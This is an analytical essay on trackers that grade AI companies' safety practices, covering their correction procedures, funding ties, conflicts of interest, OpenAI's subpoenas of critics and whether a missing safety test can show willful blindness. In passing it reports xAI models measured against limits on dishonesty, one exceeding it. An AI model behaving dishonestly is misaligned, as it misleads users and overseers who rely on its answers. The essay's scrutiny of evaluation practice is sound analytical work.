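None of the four trackers appears to publish a list of its corrections or withdrawn allegations, so readers can't easily tell a tracker that rarely makes mistakes from one that quietly fixes them. All four have some way for companies or readers to improve the record.

The best-documented case is Stein-Perlman's *questions for labs*, which he sent to AI companies in 2024 when he couldn't find public information about their practices. He gave them about a week to respond and admitted he hadn't tried very hard to get answers. At first he received one very limited reply, from someone writing in a personal capacity, and he couldn't reach Microsoft. Later Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, sent corrections and clarified some of the company's policies. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48 per cent and said he still had some of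 the feedback to work through.

The new score was presumably more accurate, but the procedure introduced another selection effect. Anthropic gained three points because an employee explained its policies to the rater. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then, so any similar mistakes in the other scores remained. The procedure favors companies whose staff read the same forums as the rater, which has little to do with safety.

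SaferAI handles changes more systematically. When a company updated its framework during the study, the researchers rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. They also published the reasons for their scores, so a company can point to the exact passage it thinks they misread. The Midas Project asks companies for comment and includes their replies, as it did with Google. Johnston invited corrections to the Seoul Tracker.

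Companies can supply evidence through the Institute's survey before the grading. But the Institute's description of the process does not mention a stage where companies can check the draft grading sheet for errors. Adding one would take little work, and the Institute could publish any objections it rejected.

Trackers also record good conduct, but unevenly. The Midas Project's report on the Seoul commitments includes some praise. The Index has a column for each company's progress, where the Institute praises Google DeepMind's watermarking, Meta's rewards for people who report catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's regular reports on malicious uses of its systems.

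The column is empty for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies with failing grades. Yet xAI had reported in April 2026 that a new model was well below its limit on dishonesty. That result came from a modified test, so the Institute may have had reason to leave it out. But a tracker that records a company's failure on a test should at least mention a later result.

Gallagher did this for an intermediate model. After describing how xAI had exceeded its limit, she added that the later Grok 4.1 Thinking had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". She must mean the dishonesty rate, because xAI's limit applied to that. The slip is easy to correct, but as written, the sentence could lead readers to think the model had failed to meet the limit when it had met it.

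News coverage filters the record further. The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) leaves out the progress the Institute found, though the article reports that Meta moved up from sixth place to fourth.

### ControlAI's "Artificial Guarantees"

Some collections leave out good conduct by design. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, lists broken promises, inconsistent statements and shifting positions by AI companies and their leaders. It puts a statement under the heading "What They Say" next to a contrasting action or later statement under "What They Do", so a promise that a company kept would not be included.

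The pairs of statements vary in strength. Sam Altman once said that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us". ControlAI contrasts this with later statements that his worst fear was about effects on the industry and that artificial general intelligence would change the world less than people think. The later statements may show convenient forgetting, but people are allowed to change their minds, and none of the statements was a promise.

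Of the statements by Anthropic that ControlAI pairs with later actions, the one closest to a broken promise is about advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. ControlAI says that Anthropic said it would not do this, then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company said "raises the industry bar for intelligence". A careful entry would add that it was unclear what Anthropic had committed to. In *questions for labs*, Stein-Perlman asked whether the company still considered itself bound by earlier commitments not to meaningfully advance the frontier, and why it hadn't cleared up the confusion after releasing Claude 3.

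Several other pairs, which also need care, contrast general support for regulation with lobbying against particular rules. Stein-Perlman pointed out in a comment that a company could support the goals of the EU's AI Act and still lobby to remove flaws that made its work harder without improving safety. He later added that this comment was misleading and partly a reply to a strawman. In a second addition, he wrote that he believed OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied to make the Act worse, and that this was inconsistent with what OpenAI and Altman had said in public. This supports ControlAI's charge that OpenAI lobbied the EU to reduce regulation, but his original comment is still a good reason to ask exactly what a company opposed.

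The collection was also out of date by September 2025. It still gave 2024 valuations of $18.4 billion for Anthropic and $80 billion for OpenAI. It listed Anthropic's lobbying against proposed rules in California but not its endorsement of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill only that month, so ControlAI may not have had time to add it. But the endorsement would be hard to fit into the format anyway, because it agrees with what Anthropic had said about the need for regulation.

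The study of the White House commitments has almost the opposite bias, because it gave companies credit for constructive steps regardless of what else they had done. ControlAI's list and OpenAI's high score in that study could both be accurate, because a company can do most of what it promised the White House and still lobby against laws it claims to support.

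## Funding, allies and political aims of the trackers

People who distrust the trackers make three charges against them and often run them together:

- Party politics: the tracker helps one political party.
- Commitment to a cause: its makers had already decided that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it.
- Service to a rival: someone with a stake in a competing company pays for the criticism or steers it.

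A partisan tracker would go easy on companies close to its party. A tracker committed to regulation would tend to mark down the whole industry and reward companies that support new laws. A tracker working for a rival company would go easy on that rival. The trackers' finances and campaigns provide plenty of evidence of commitment to a cause, little of party politics, and almost none that any tracker works for Elon Musk, the rival OpenAI suspected, though ties to Anthropic are harder to dismiss.

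### The Midas Project's money and campaigns

The Midas Project had one employee, Tyler Johnston, in October 2025, according to Field's (2025) report for The Verge, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston told Field that the group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. In its first months, in 2024, it operated on less than $25,000 and relied on volunteers, Johnston wrote in a funding appeal on Manifund, *The Midas Project*. He had previously worked at the Humane League and the Good Food Institute, two nonprofits that want to change how companies produce food.

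The Midas Project has combined tracking with campaigning from the beginning. In its first months, it pressed an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities, co-led a petition against OpenAI, joined a campaign against political deepfakes, and built a platform for monitoring changes to companies' safety policies.

On its donation page, the Midas Project rules out direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and gifts from their leaders. In a passage of the OpenAI Files that Filonov quotes, the group and its co-publisher, the Tech Oversight Project, state that they received no funding, editorial guidance or other support from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. Outsiders can't fully verify this, because American nonprofits' public tax filings generally don't name donors. But the filings do show total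 income, and an income below $75,000 leaves little room for large undisclosed donations.

The strongest evidence of partisanship concerns the co-publisher, the Tech Oversight Project. Its page *A.I*, which lists its work, includes a coalition letter urging politicians to disavow support from "Trump-Backed AI Super PACs". (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums.) The Midas Project has also clashed with the industry's lobbyists. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* recounts that The Midas Project helped expose several anonymous accounts on X, and that the lobbying group Build American AI then admitted one of its outside vendors was behind them. That dispute was over deceptive lobbying, which a group from either party could have opposed.

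### The Future of Life Institute's donors

The Future of Life Institute is much larger, with more than 35 full-time staff. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other organizations and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

Elon Musk provided the seed money for the Future of Life Institute's academic grant program on AI safety shortly after the Institute was founded in 2014, according to its *Finances* page. Longterm Wiki puts his gift at $10 million in 2015. That is about 1.5 per cent of what Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Institute in 2021, which InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports was cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million. The Institute says that Buterin's gift was unconditional and that he has no role in its decisions.

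This money is hard to trace through the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The Institute recorded losses of about $214 million on sales of assets in 2021 and 2022, and it made grants of $372.7 million in 2022, according to accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobby register. By the end of 2024 it had net assets of only $5.1 million, yet it says that an endowment covered the gap between its income and its spending in 2025. The endowment is therefore probably in a related organization, which also seems to pay the Institute's president, Max Tegmark. The tax filing lists his 2024 compensation of about $458,000 as coming from a related body. Anyone who judged the Institute's resources by its own balance sheet would greatly underestimate them.

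The Institute accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. As worded, this covers companies but not their investors. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, has given money to the Institute and is one of its five directors. The Institute says he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. The directors don't grade companies, but Tallinn helps govern the organization whose staff choose the reviewers and write the grading sheets.

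The Institute has also received money from funders close to effective altruism. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These grants show shared concerns about AI but are small next to Buterin's gift.

### Its campaign for regulation

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. Its home page lists the campaign and the AI Safety Index among its recent projects. The Institute had already used the Index to argue for regulation. The press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quotes Tegmark complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards.

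The Institute therefore has an interest in the result, because its campaigners would have found it harder to explain why voluntary measures were inadequate if every company had earned an A. This interest doesn't mean the low grades are wrong, but readers should know about it.

The campaign isn't obviously partisan, and its partners suggest that it isn't trying to help the Democrats. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Institute on training crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. The first signatories of the Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who are on the right, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security advisor.

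### Reviewers who lead advocacy groups

Two of the seven reviewers for the July 2026 Index founded groups that try to influence AI policy. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode and is its president. The Future of Life Institute lists both affiliations in the reviewers' biographies. It also quotes Krueger calling the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

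Revanur's position is more awkward. Encode worked on SB 53 and filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin also publicly rejected OpenAI's defense in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The biography mentions Encode's advocacy but not its legal conflict with OpenAI, one of the companies under review.

If all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in every domain and one marked it a full letter too low throughout, correcting those marks would raise its score by one-seventh of a point, from 2.28 to 2.42, and its grade from C to C+. It would still rank second. Fewer than seven people may grade a domain, so one reviewer's influence there could be larger. There is no evidence that Revanur graded OpenAI unfairly, but it can't be ruled out because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The Institute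 could avoid the problem by having reviewers skip any company with which they or their organizations are in a legal dispute.

### SaferAI's work for G42

SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework, and then ranked that framework third out of twelve, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. This is the clearest conflict of interest in any of the trackers, because SaferAI had a stake in the quality of a framework it rated. Readers would want to know who worked on both the framework and the rating, and whether G42 paid for the help.

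G42 owes its position to its risk governance score, which was 38 per cent against a median of 20. With the median score there, its total would have been about 20 per cent instead of 24, behind Meta and level with Google DeepMind. The governance criteria are therefore the first place to look for favoritism, and Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for every score there.

The scores could be fair and still overstate G42's safety. An adviser who knows what a good framework should contain will recommend those things, and the resulting document will score well on a checklist that the adviser's colleagues wrote. But this advantage was limited, since G42 scored no higher than Anthropic or OpenAI even with SaferAI's help.

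AI Lab Watch has no comparable financial tie, because Stein-Perlman ran it without funding or an organization behind it. Anyone alleging bias therefore has to point to his beliefs and his friends. He was open about his beliefs but said less about himself, and one reader complained that the site had no personal information about him or his credentials.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk was suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit into a more conventional business. OpenAI used the case to test the charge that trackers were serving a rival, but its inquiries went far beyond that question. On 19 August 2025 a man brought legal documents to Johnston's home while Johnston was traveling in California. OpenAI then emailed two 15-page subpoenas, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally.

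OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had funded the group. It also demanded, as Field reports:

- the names of all its funders, with the dates and amounts of their gifts;
- all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure, and about any change to them.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the demand covered communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Some material behind the OpenAI Files came from confidential conversations with former employees. Full compliance would have shown OpenAI who had talked to its critics and might have made others less willing to talk.

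OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute. The institute received its subpoena on 2 October, after Tegmark had personally received one in August. OpenAI asked Encode for documents about SB 53 and its possible effect on the company, a request that is difficult to connect with Musk's lawsuit.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit and that the company was defending itself. He said Encode had entered the case by filing a brief, and that other groups had opposed the restructuring at the same time and might have had Musk's backing. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to harmonize the bill with other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the critics kept avoiding the question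 of who funded them and that their backers might own shares in competitors worth billions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

This concern was reasonable in principle. A nonprofit can be a front for a competitor, and the Future of Life Institute had taken money from Musk, though a decade earlier. Some of the other evidence was poor. OpenAI suspected that one group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, was connected to Musk partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple behind the company explained that they had named it after the street's former name.

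*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that Kwon listed the Midas Project among organizations that were "suddenly newly formed". Johnston answered that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken money from him. If OpenAI had asked about Musk's funding, he wrote, he would have replied "man I wish". The group's age puts its founding in March 2024, weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI, so Kwon had a point about the timing. But nothing else connected the two events, and Johnston noted that his group had said Musk ran xAI so horridly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

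James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the question of Musk's funding was relevant to the lawsuit. He considered such broad demands on nonprofits oppressive. In *OpenAI #15*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's talk of a conspiracy was probably mostly a tactic, and that it would be worse if the company believed what it was saying. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", though he agreed that Musk was out to get the company.

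A judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company said in August that the court was reconsidering because OpenAI was trying to obtain so much. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about the $97.4 billion offer and any involvement by Meta, ruling that they must wait.

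Johnston's lawyers told him that he didn't have to produce everything, and as of October 2025 he had not. But when he applied for legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the fight between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston called this "another way of constraining speech". OpenAI may not have intended it, but a watchdog that can't get insurance has to consider more carefully which allegations it can afford to defend.

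Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk's case went to trial in Oakland the following year, and that he sought up to $134 billion and the reversal of the restructuring. There is no public evidence that Musk funded the Midas Project.

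The subpoenas also gave Johnston a personal reason to resent OpenAI, and the Midas Project made all of its allegations that OpenAI broke SB 53 after receiving them. The group had already been campaigning against OpenAI for a year before the subpoenas, so the dispute can't explain its interest in the company, but it could affect how charitably the group reads an ambiguous document.

### The case that the trackers are a lobby

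Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology investors and AI companies, describes its opponents as a "vast force" trying to slow down AI and create a patchwork of rules. Senior officials in the Trump administration have been harsher. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini and Nolan also cite a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left.

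*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, calls people who evaluate AI companies a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and says they use allies in government, industry and the media to become overseers of the technology. Its main example is METR, which it describes as Anthropic's favored evaluator. It also criticizes METR's chief executive for arguing for open borders.

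A person's opinion of immigration has no obvious bearing on how well they test a model, and none of these critics was discussing a tracker's scores. Critics could make a much better case from the trackers' own records. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation and publishes grades that make regulation look necessary. A company must advocate stronger standards to earn the institute's top grade for information sharing. One of the institute's reviewers leads a group that worked on SB 53. The Midas Project has accused companies of breaking that law, and a lawyer from the reviewer's group has told the press that the accusation is sound. An opponent of the law could reasonably see this as a single campaign in which the same few people write the rules, report violations and grade the companies.

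Much of this is true, and the people involved openly want regulation. Revanur answered OpenAI's suspicions by saying that Encode respects the company, wants its mission to succeed, and is involved because it wants the technology to develop openly and responsibly. This is a good reply to the charge that Encode works for a rival, but it also confirms that Encode is committed to a cause. That commitment is unsurprising, since few people would spend their evenings comparing versions of a safety framework unless they thought the subject was important.

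Defenders of the trackers can also point out that the companies have far more money. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by the autumn of 2025, more than 1,300 times the Midas Project's income for the previous year. The comparison is fair for the Midas Project but weaker for the Future of Life Institute, which can pay for multimillion-dollar campaigns of its own.

Forlini and Nolan suggest that officials attack effective altruism to discredit a broader worry about AI before it leads to legislation. In a Politico poll they cite, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Public agreement doesn't make the trackers accurate, but it does make their concerns harder to describe as partisan or fringe.

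### Whether friends and enemies get different scores

If these ties influenced the scores, raters' friends should do surprisingly well and their opponents surprisingly badly.

| Company | Tie to the tracker | Score that bias would predict | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Its founder gave the Future of Life Institute early funding | High | F, seventh of nine |
| Z.ai | Its chief executive signed the call to ban superintelligence that the Institute promoted | High | D-, with an F for existential safety |
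| OpenAI | It subpoenaed the Institute and a reviewer's organization | Low | C, second of nine |
| Anthropic | A director of the Institute led an early funding round | High | C+, first of nine |
| G42 | SaferAI helped to write its framework | High | 24%, third of twelve |

The results for xAI and OpenAI are strong evidence that the Index was not serving Musk's interests. His company, xAI, received a failing grade from an organization he had once funded, while OpenAI, which he was suing, came second. OpenAI's grade rose from C to C+ between July and December 2025, although it had served its subpoenas in the meantime. The panel also named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment in 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if it were hostile to the company.

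Party or national loyalty doesn't explain the ranking well either. One of the three companies with failing grades is American, one is Chinese and one is French. DeepSeek failed even though the panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. xAI also came near the bottom of SaferAI's ranking, which judged the company only on what was in its framework, so it's less likely that xAI did badly because Musk is on the right.

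Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. People worried about AI risk are often accused of preferring Anthropic because they know and like its staff. When AI Lab Watch launched, a reader who welcomed the site admitted that the accusation had some merit, because many of these people could explain only shallowly how Anthropic differed from OpenAI. The reader hoped the site would give them better reasons.

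Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grows with the raters' discretion, as it would if they favored Anthropic. In the academic study of the White House commitments, which used yes-or-no questions, Anthropic scored 80 per cent and OpenAI 83. SaferAI used detailed criteria and put Anthropic one point ahead. In the July 2026 Index, where reviewers chose their own weights, Anthropic led by 2.66 to 2.28. AI Lab Watch, where one person decided everything, gave Anthropic 27 per cent and OpenAI 17.

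The pattern is suggestive at most, because the methods that allow more discretion also cover more of what companies do, and Anthropic may be better in those additional areas. Much of its lead in AI Lab Watch came from safety research and risk assessment, which SaferAI deliberately left out of its ratings.

The trackers also criticize Anthropic. The Index's reviewers objected to its "questionable military engagements", and the Institute told it to reverse its retreat from its pause commitment. In the Midas Project's newsletter, Gallagher accused it of designing its legal compliance document to be easy to pass, an accusation that went beyond the evidence. Any favoritism probably comes more from small advantages than from excused failures. For example, Anthropic gained three points on AI Lab Watch after an employee who read the same forum sent corrections.

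This comparison can't detect a bias against the whole industry. If reviewers who want regulation marked every company half a letter grade too low, the ranking would stay the same. Reviewers' commitment to a cause is therefore a better reason to doubt that Anthropic deserves only a C+ than to doubt that it deserves a higher grade than xAI.

### Why motive matters more for judgments than for entries

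A reader who sees a low grade has to trust the rater's judgment, so it matters whether the rater wanted the grade to be low. Suppose that half of all companies are careless, and that a neutral rater gives a low grade to 80 per cent of the careless companies and 20 per cent of the careful ones. A company with a low grade then has an 80 per cent chance of being careless. If a rater who wants to make the industry look bad instead gives low grades to 90 per cent of the careless companies and 60 per cent of the careful ones, that chance falls to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent the reader started with.

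The hostile rater's praise is still informative, because this rater gives a high grade to 40 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones, the same four-to-one ratio as the neutral rater. These numbers are invented, but they show why the panel's praise for OpenAI's testing deserves more weight than its general complaints about the industry.

Readers can check a tracker's entry against its source. If xAI set a limit of 50 per cent and then published a result of 71.9 per cent, it doesn't matter whether the person who noticed was a rival, a campaigner or someone with a grudge. Motive can still influence which companies a tracker examines, which facts it leaves out, and how it describes what it found. Readers can correct for some of this by reading the original document and the company's reply, but finding what a tracker never looked for takes much more work.

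The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex came from a man whom OpenAI had subpoenaed six months earlier, and one of its most quotable supporters was a lawyer with the same grievance. Neither man's opinion of OpenAI's wording deserves much weight by itself, but readers can check the wording in a public table without trusting either of them.

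## From a low score to a claim of willful blindness

A reader who checks the GPT-5.3-Codex table and sides with the critics has grounds to say that OpenAI departed from its own framework. To accuse OpenAI of willful blindness, the reader would also need to show that someone there thought the model was very probably dangerous and deliberately avoided confirming it. Trackers rarely have evidence of such a belief, and as evidence of deliberate avoidance they can usually show only that a test is missing or weak.

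It also matters who that someone was. A tracker grades a company as a whole, which doesn't show what any particular person there believed. In the deep-fryer case, much of the evidence concerned Pentalpha's president, whose experience with patents suggested what he believed. At a large AI developer, the researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous and the executive who cuts the testing may never have spoken to each other. American courts disagree about whether to add together what different employees knew. A federal appeals court allowed it in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but other courts have refused when the charge depends on intent. The safest case would show that the same person suspected the danger and cut the testing.

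### Five explanations for a missing test

When a company releases a model without a test that outsiders expected, at least five explanations are possible, and several can be true at once.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate avoidance | Someone who expects a bad result cancels, narrows or delays the test | The company soon commissions a harder test |
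| Testing done but unpublished | Dated test logs, or a confidential report to a regulator | Nobody can produce any results |
| Haste | The company cut all its safety tests by about as much | It cut only the tests that could trigger costly safeguards |
| Lack of a method | Records of failed attempts to build a test | Someone had offered the company a test that worked |
| Honest disagreement about the risk | A written analysis from before the release | The company's own experts rejected that analysis at the time |

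Almost all of this evidence is inside the companies. Dated logs, for example, would settle whether Google really ran additional evaluations of Deep Think.

Haste is the hardest explanation to tell apart from avoidance, because in both cases somebody decides not to test. For example, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model. It alleges that OpenAI then moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before Google's release and did one week of evaluation instead of the months required, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to one employee, OpenAI planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

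Refusing a request for more testing is a deliberate act, a little like the car salesman's instruction to his mechanic. But the motive alleged in the complaint is to beat Google, and an executive with that motive would have refused whatever he expected the tests to find. It would help to know which tests OpenAI shortened. A company in a hurry has reason to shorten all its safety tests, including those it expects to pass. If OpenAI had shortened only the tests whose results might have delayed the launch, haste would be a less convincing explanation.

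The lack of a good testing method is a better excuse with some dangers than with others. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that helps a novice plan an attack has that ability, but a model that fails to help may have it too, because the testers may not have asked in the right way. The paper also argues that current methods can't robustly assess risks from autonomous systems, which supports OpenAI's explanation for relying on proxy tests of autonomy.

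However, a company that wants to stay ignorant has the most to fear from the lower bound, because a single clear success would show that the model is dangerous. The fact that no test can prove a model safe is therefore a poor reason to skip testing.

Honest disagreement is also more plausible than critics sometimes assume. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against misuse and theft because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's risk was low. More than nine months later, despite efforts that included a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects companies to be in it for a long time. The legal test requires a belief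 that the danger is highly probable, and someone in the grey zone may know only that it is possible.

### How much one entry should change a reader's mind

A short calculation shows how little a single entry can prove. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual company.

Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company deliberately avoided testing for some danger. A tracker then publishes an entry about the missing test. Such an entry is 80 per cent likely if the company avoided testing, and 50 per cent likely if it did not, because the other explanations also leave gaps in the record. Out of 100 companies like this one:

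- 20 avoided testing, and 16 of them get an entry.
- 80 did not avoid testing, and 40 of them get an entry.

Of the 56 companies with an entry, 16 (about 29 per cent) avoided testing. An entry should make the reader more suspicious of a company, but it is still much more likely that the company didn't avoid testing.

A reader's starting point matters more than the entry. A reader who began at 5 per cent would end at 8, and one who began at 50 would end at 62, so the two could agree about the entry and still disagree about the company.

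The 29 per cent is the chance of avoidance, which is only one of the two parts of the legal test for willful blindness. If the person responsible also thought the danger highly probable in half of those cases, the chance of willful blindness would be about 14 per cent.

The calculation greatly overstates the probability of avoidance if the reader counts the same event more than once. The entry is 1.6 times as likely if the company avoided testing (80 ÷ 50), so it multiplies the odds of avoidance by 1.6. Suppose that a newspaper then reports the entry and a scorecard cites the newspaper. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, a reader who treats these as three independent pieces of evidence would calculate 0.25 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 = 1.02, a probability of about 51 per cent. That would barely satisfy the usual civil standard of proof, more likely than not, although the newspaper and the scorecard added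 no new evidence.

The mistake is easy to make because trackers and journalists rely on one another. Once the entry exists, the newspaper and the scorecard are about equally likely to repeat it whether or not the company avoided testing. Each repetition should therefore multiply the odds by about 1, which leaves the probability at 29 per cent.

Entries about separate events can add evidence of willful blindness, but if the events have a common cause, they add less than multiplying their likelihood ratios would suggest. For example, a company that rushes every release will skip many tests even if nobody is trying to avoid a result.

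An internal message telling staff to skip a test because of what it might find would be far more informative. Suppose investigators would find such a message in 10 per cent of cases where a company avoided testing and in 0.1 per cent of other cases. Finding one would raise the probability that the company avoided testing from 29 to about 98 per cent.

### Karnofsky's account of pressure at Anthropic

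Nobody has published a message like that, but Karnofsky described a motive for not finding a danger. Gallagher quotes his remark about pressure, which is more specific in its original context.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Karnofsky says people generally understood two of the higher thresholds, one for weapons and one for automated AI research, to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years.

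Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company", and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little from it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to declare that the company's protections were on track to be strong enough. He added that he didn't think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls".

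This is good evidence of a motive, but it doesn't establish willful blindness. He describes pressure on how Anthropic interpreted evidence, not on whether it looked for any. If pressure persuades someone that a model is safe, their judgment is biased, but they don't believe the danger is highly probable, so they don't meet the first part of the legal test. The leaders' forecast was also about future models, so it isn't evidence that they believed an existing model had crossed a threshold.

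Anthropic's conduct in May 2025 is some evidence in its favor. It accepted an inconvenient conclusion about its model and then kept investigating. But Karnofsky says the protections Anthropic needed at that stage were achievable, at least on one reading of its security standard, so its conduct then is weak evidence of what it would do if being equally honest meant pausing for several years.

Karnofsky had pushed for the new policy for about a year, so he had an interest both in stressing the pressure and in denying that Anthropic had given in to it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky began advising on the policy about a year after Anthropic first adopted it and joined full-time in January 2025, so he can say less about earlier decisions. He volunteered the information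 about the pressure, which makes him more believable, but people under pressure are not always good judges of whether they gave in. To test his denial, an investigator could compare draft risk assessments with the final versions and talk to any employees who disagreed with them.

Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic will find it easier to be honest about risk now that it has removed the severe consequences of reaching certain conclusions. If he is right, dropping the promise to pause reduced the company's motive for willful blindness, though it also removed whatever protection the promise gave the public. A tracker can reasonably lower Anthropic's score for dropping the promise, but the lower score would not be evidence that the company had become less willing to look for danger.

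### Which tracker material comes closest

The following ranking starts with the material that could best support a claim of willful blindness.

| Material | What it shows about belief | What it shows about avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand accounts from insiders, such as some of those behind the OpenAI Files | Potentially a lot | Potentially a lot |
| A weak test that a company repeats after its weakness is known, such as Meta's hacking tests | Little: Meta knew that the test was weak, not that the model was dangerous | Some, though Meta disclosed the weakness |
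| A withdrawn promise to look for danger, such as OpenAI's workstream on new kinds of risk | Little | Some, though the work may have continued |
| A promised assessment that never appears, such as the loss-of-control tier for GPT-6 Astra | Some, from the company's own warnings | Little, because the assessment may exist in private |
| A zero on one criterion | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| An overall grade | Nothing | Nothing |

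A broken promise to run a test is stronger evidence of willful blindness than a score of zero, because somebody probably had to decide to drop the test, or at least to release the model without it. That decision could count as the deliberate act that willful blindness legally requires, provided an investigator can find out who made it and why.

xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 doesn't fit on the list, because xAI knew the test result when it went ahead. Such a company may well be more blameworthy than a willfully blind one. It just needs a different accusation.

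Not every account in the OpenAI Files would belong at the top. An anonymous former employee's general complaint about the company's culture would rank much lower than the account of a named person who was in the room when someone canceled a test.

### When every company scores near zero

No company scored above 10 per cent on SaferAI's criterion about looking for unknown risks before release. Critics could call this a failure of the whole industry. The companies could answer that SaferAI had invented a standard and then marked them down for not meeting it.

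Under American negligence law, following an industry's common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two coal barges had been lost in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so they missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs partly responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

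Hand also pointed out that adequate receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether companies had a workable way to look for unknown risks. There is some evidence that they did. Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022, and OpenAI once promised to work on identifying new kinds of risk, so neither can easily claim that the idea was unheard of. But a captain who heard a weather report knew fairly clearly what to do, whereas a team looking for unknown dangers may find nothing and still not know whether the model is safe.

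Neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 expressly requires companies to search for unlisted dangers, and the scores measure written promises rather than practice. But if the companies didn't search, a critic could reasonably argue that they had all been careless.

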